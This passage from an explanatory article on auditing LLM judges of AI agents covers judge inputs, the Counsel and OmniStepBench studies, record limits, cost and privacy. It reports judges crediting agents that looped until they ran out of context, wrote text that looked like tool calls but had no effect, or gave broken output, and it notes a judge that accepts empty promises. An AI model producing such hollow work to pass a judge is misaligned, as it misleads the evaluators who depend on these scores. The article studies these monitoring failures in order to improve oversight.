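They then had a second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, repeat the matching. On RAGTruth it agreed with the first model on 92% of decisions for the blind judge and 96% for the informed one. On FRANK it was stricter, crediting each judge with about 20 points fewer errors. The gap between the judges barely changed, but the absolute figures for FRANK depend on which model does the matching. A human check of even 50 of these decisions would have been useful.

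An auditor can avoid the matching problem by asking the judge for a yes or no on each criterion, as in the airline table. Numerical ratings need a separate check. Without a reference answer, the judges that Guerra and colleagues tested rated known-correct answers 4 or 5 out of 5 only 73.3% of the time. A low rating from such a judge may therefore reflect how it uses the scale rather than an error in the answer.

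### Why the inputs should differ

A judge given exactly the agent's input would lack information it may need, such as the final database, which the agent never saw, or a reference answer, which the agent must not see. Some of the agent's input can also mislead the judge. Guerra and colleagues compare this with clinical trials, where assessors often aren't told which treatment each patient received, in case their expectations affect the assessment. In their experiment, reading other agents' replies shifted the judges' ratings.

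The right input also depends on when the judge has to decide. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that could step in during a run. For each step, the judge received the conversation up to that point, the agent's tool descriptions and the step itself, but nothing later. The tool descriptions matter because the judge also looks for wrong or unnecessary tool calls.

This judge can't verify whether an agent will keep a promise, so its prompt instructs it to assume the agent will, except at the last step. This rule avoids false alarms about work the agent hasn't reached yet, but it also means the judge will accept an empty promise until the end of the run.

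People then reviewed 1,131 criticisms that the judges had made of runs on τ-bench and DA-Code, a benchmark of data analysis. One judge, GPT-OSS-120B, worked at two levels of reasoning effort with the same input:

| People's verdict on the criticism | High effort | Low effort |
|---|---|---|
| Right place and right reason | 250 | 157 |
| Right place, poor reason | 112 | 109 |
| Should not have flagged the step | 68 | 187 |
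| Total | 430 | 453 |

The share of wrongly flagged steps was 16% at high effort and 41% at low effort, so a matched input doesn't guarantee that a judge will use it well. The paper's headline figures for its strongest judge are higher than these pooled counts, at about 88% (versus 84%) for the right place and 65% (versus 58%) for the right reason.

The reviewers saw the whole run, including later steps, so they may have rejected some criticisms because of evidence the judges couldn't have had. They also reviewed only flagged steps, so the study doesn't measure how many errors the judges missed.

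In *OmniStepBench*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) judged finished runs and looked for the opposite mistake, giving an agent credit it hadn't earned. Their first judge received the task, a summary of the run, the final files and the scoring rubric. A program then picked out positive scores with little evidence of work behind them, based on signs such as whether the agent had called a tool or written a file. For those cases, a second judge from a different model family received the full record of the run and the first judge's score and reasons.

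Of 4,096 scores that involved the first judge, the program flagged 182, and the second judge set 143 of those to zero:

| What the first judge had credited | Cases |
|---|---|
| An agent that repeated itself until it ran out of context | 86 |
| An answer that appeared only in the rubric | 26 |
| Text that looked like a tool call but had no effect | 20 |
| Broken or incomplete output | 7 |
| A run that had timed out | 4 |

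The 26 rubric cases show how an added field can mislead the judge. In one, the agent had to find unusual values in a table and replied that there were none. The rubric contained the correct answer, which named two. The judge mistook that answer for the agent's reply and praised the agent for finding both. An auditor can test for this error by giving the judge an empty reply along with the rubric.

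In another case, the agent had to write an answer to a file. It produced the right answer inside text that looked like a command to write the file, but no file existed. The first judge gave it full credit.

The second judge didn't review the other 3,914 scores. Some of those may be too low, since the program considered only positive scores. Others may involve an agent that broke a rule while doing plenty of work, which the program's signs of inactivity wouldn't reveal. The second judge may also have relied on the first judge's reasons. It was Claude Opus 4.6, one of the 42 models under evaluation, and a model from outside the evaluation would have been preferable.

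### What the stored record allows

An audit can recover only information that someone saved. Zhao and colleagues point out that either a sparse record or a weak auditing method can produce the same low score, so the score alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

In one test, eleven language models read only the first 1,500 characters of each step in 126 failed runs and tried to name the step that had caused each failure. The best of them, GPT-5.5, was right in 45.2% of runs. In a separate test, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45.2% and 50.0%. The models may have overlooked the decisive evidence, or the limit may have removed it. Running them again on the full steps, if those still exist, would help show which happened.

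To isolate the effect of the record, the researchers gave the same detection methods growing portions of each run. One method predicted failures in coding runs with a score of 0.742 from the first quarter of the record and 0.804 from all of it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even this comparison includes a clue that a real monitor wouldn't have, because the length of the first quarter reveals the length of the whole run, and failed runs in this dataset tended to be shorter. A flexible model that used only the size of the run scored 0.794 at the first-quarter point.

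### Cost, context length and privacy

Such an audit can cost less than $100 in model calls. Suppose an auditor judges 100 items three times with each of five versions of the input, for 1,500 calls. With 10,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens per call, at the list prices in Kumar and colleagues, this would cost about $6 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and $94 with Claude Opus 4.8. Storage is also cheap, since the published archive of agent runs described earlier takes up less than half a megabyte per run.

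The reviewers for Pisupati and colleagues needed about 20 minutes for each τ-bench run and 30 for each data-analysis run, so reviewing 100 τ-bench runs would take more than 30 hours. Comparing the judge's input with the evaluated system's requires much less reading. A template with no slot for the policy omits it from every item, so checking a handful of items will reveal the fault. A length limit affects only long runs, so the auditor should include the longest ones.

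A full record may also be too long for the judge, or long enough that the judge misses the relevant part. The criteria table lists what each decision needs, so the harness can give the judge one criterion at a time with only that evidence. Selecting only the relevant part of the source worked well on RAGTruth, but a selection step can drop something important. The auditor can test for this by planting faults in the parts that the step usually leaves out. Sending only doubtful cases to a judge with the full record, as Liu and colleagues did, also saves space, but it requires a good rule for deciding which cases are doubtful.

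Privacy is a harder objection to giving the judge a complete record. An airline conversation contains names, travel plans and payment details, and using another company's model as the judge would give that company access to them. The harness can replace personal details with placeholders, as long as each detail has its own placeholder throughout the record. Otherwise the judge can't tell whether the agent changed the right person's booking. The auditor should plant faults in the redacted records too, because redaction can remove evidence the judge needs to apply a criterion.

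Some checks don't require anyone to read the text. If the harness stores a fingerprint of each field for both the evaluated system and the judge, matching fingerprints show that the field arrived unchanged. Different fingerprints show that the field changed, but not whether it was shortened or summarised. The fingerprints should depend on a secret key, because somebody could otherwise recover a phone number by fingerprinting every possible number and looking for a match.

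Redaction has to come before the first release. Zhao and colleagues removed the free-text descriptions from their published configurations because some contained contact details, and a later scan for seven kinds of identifier found none. But earlier public versions included the descriptions, which anyone can still read in the repository's history.
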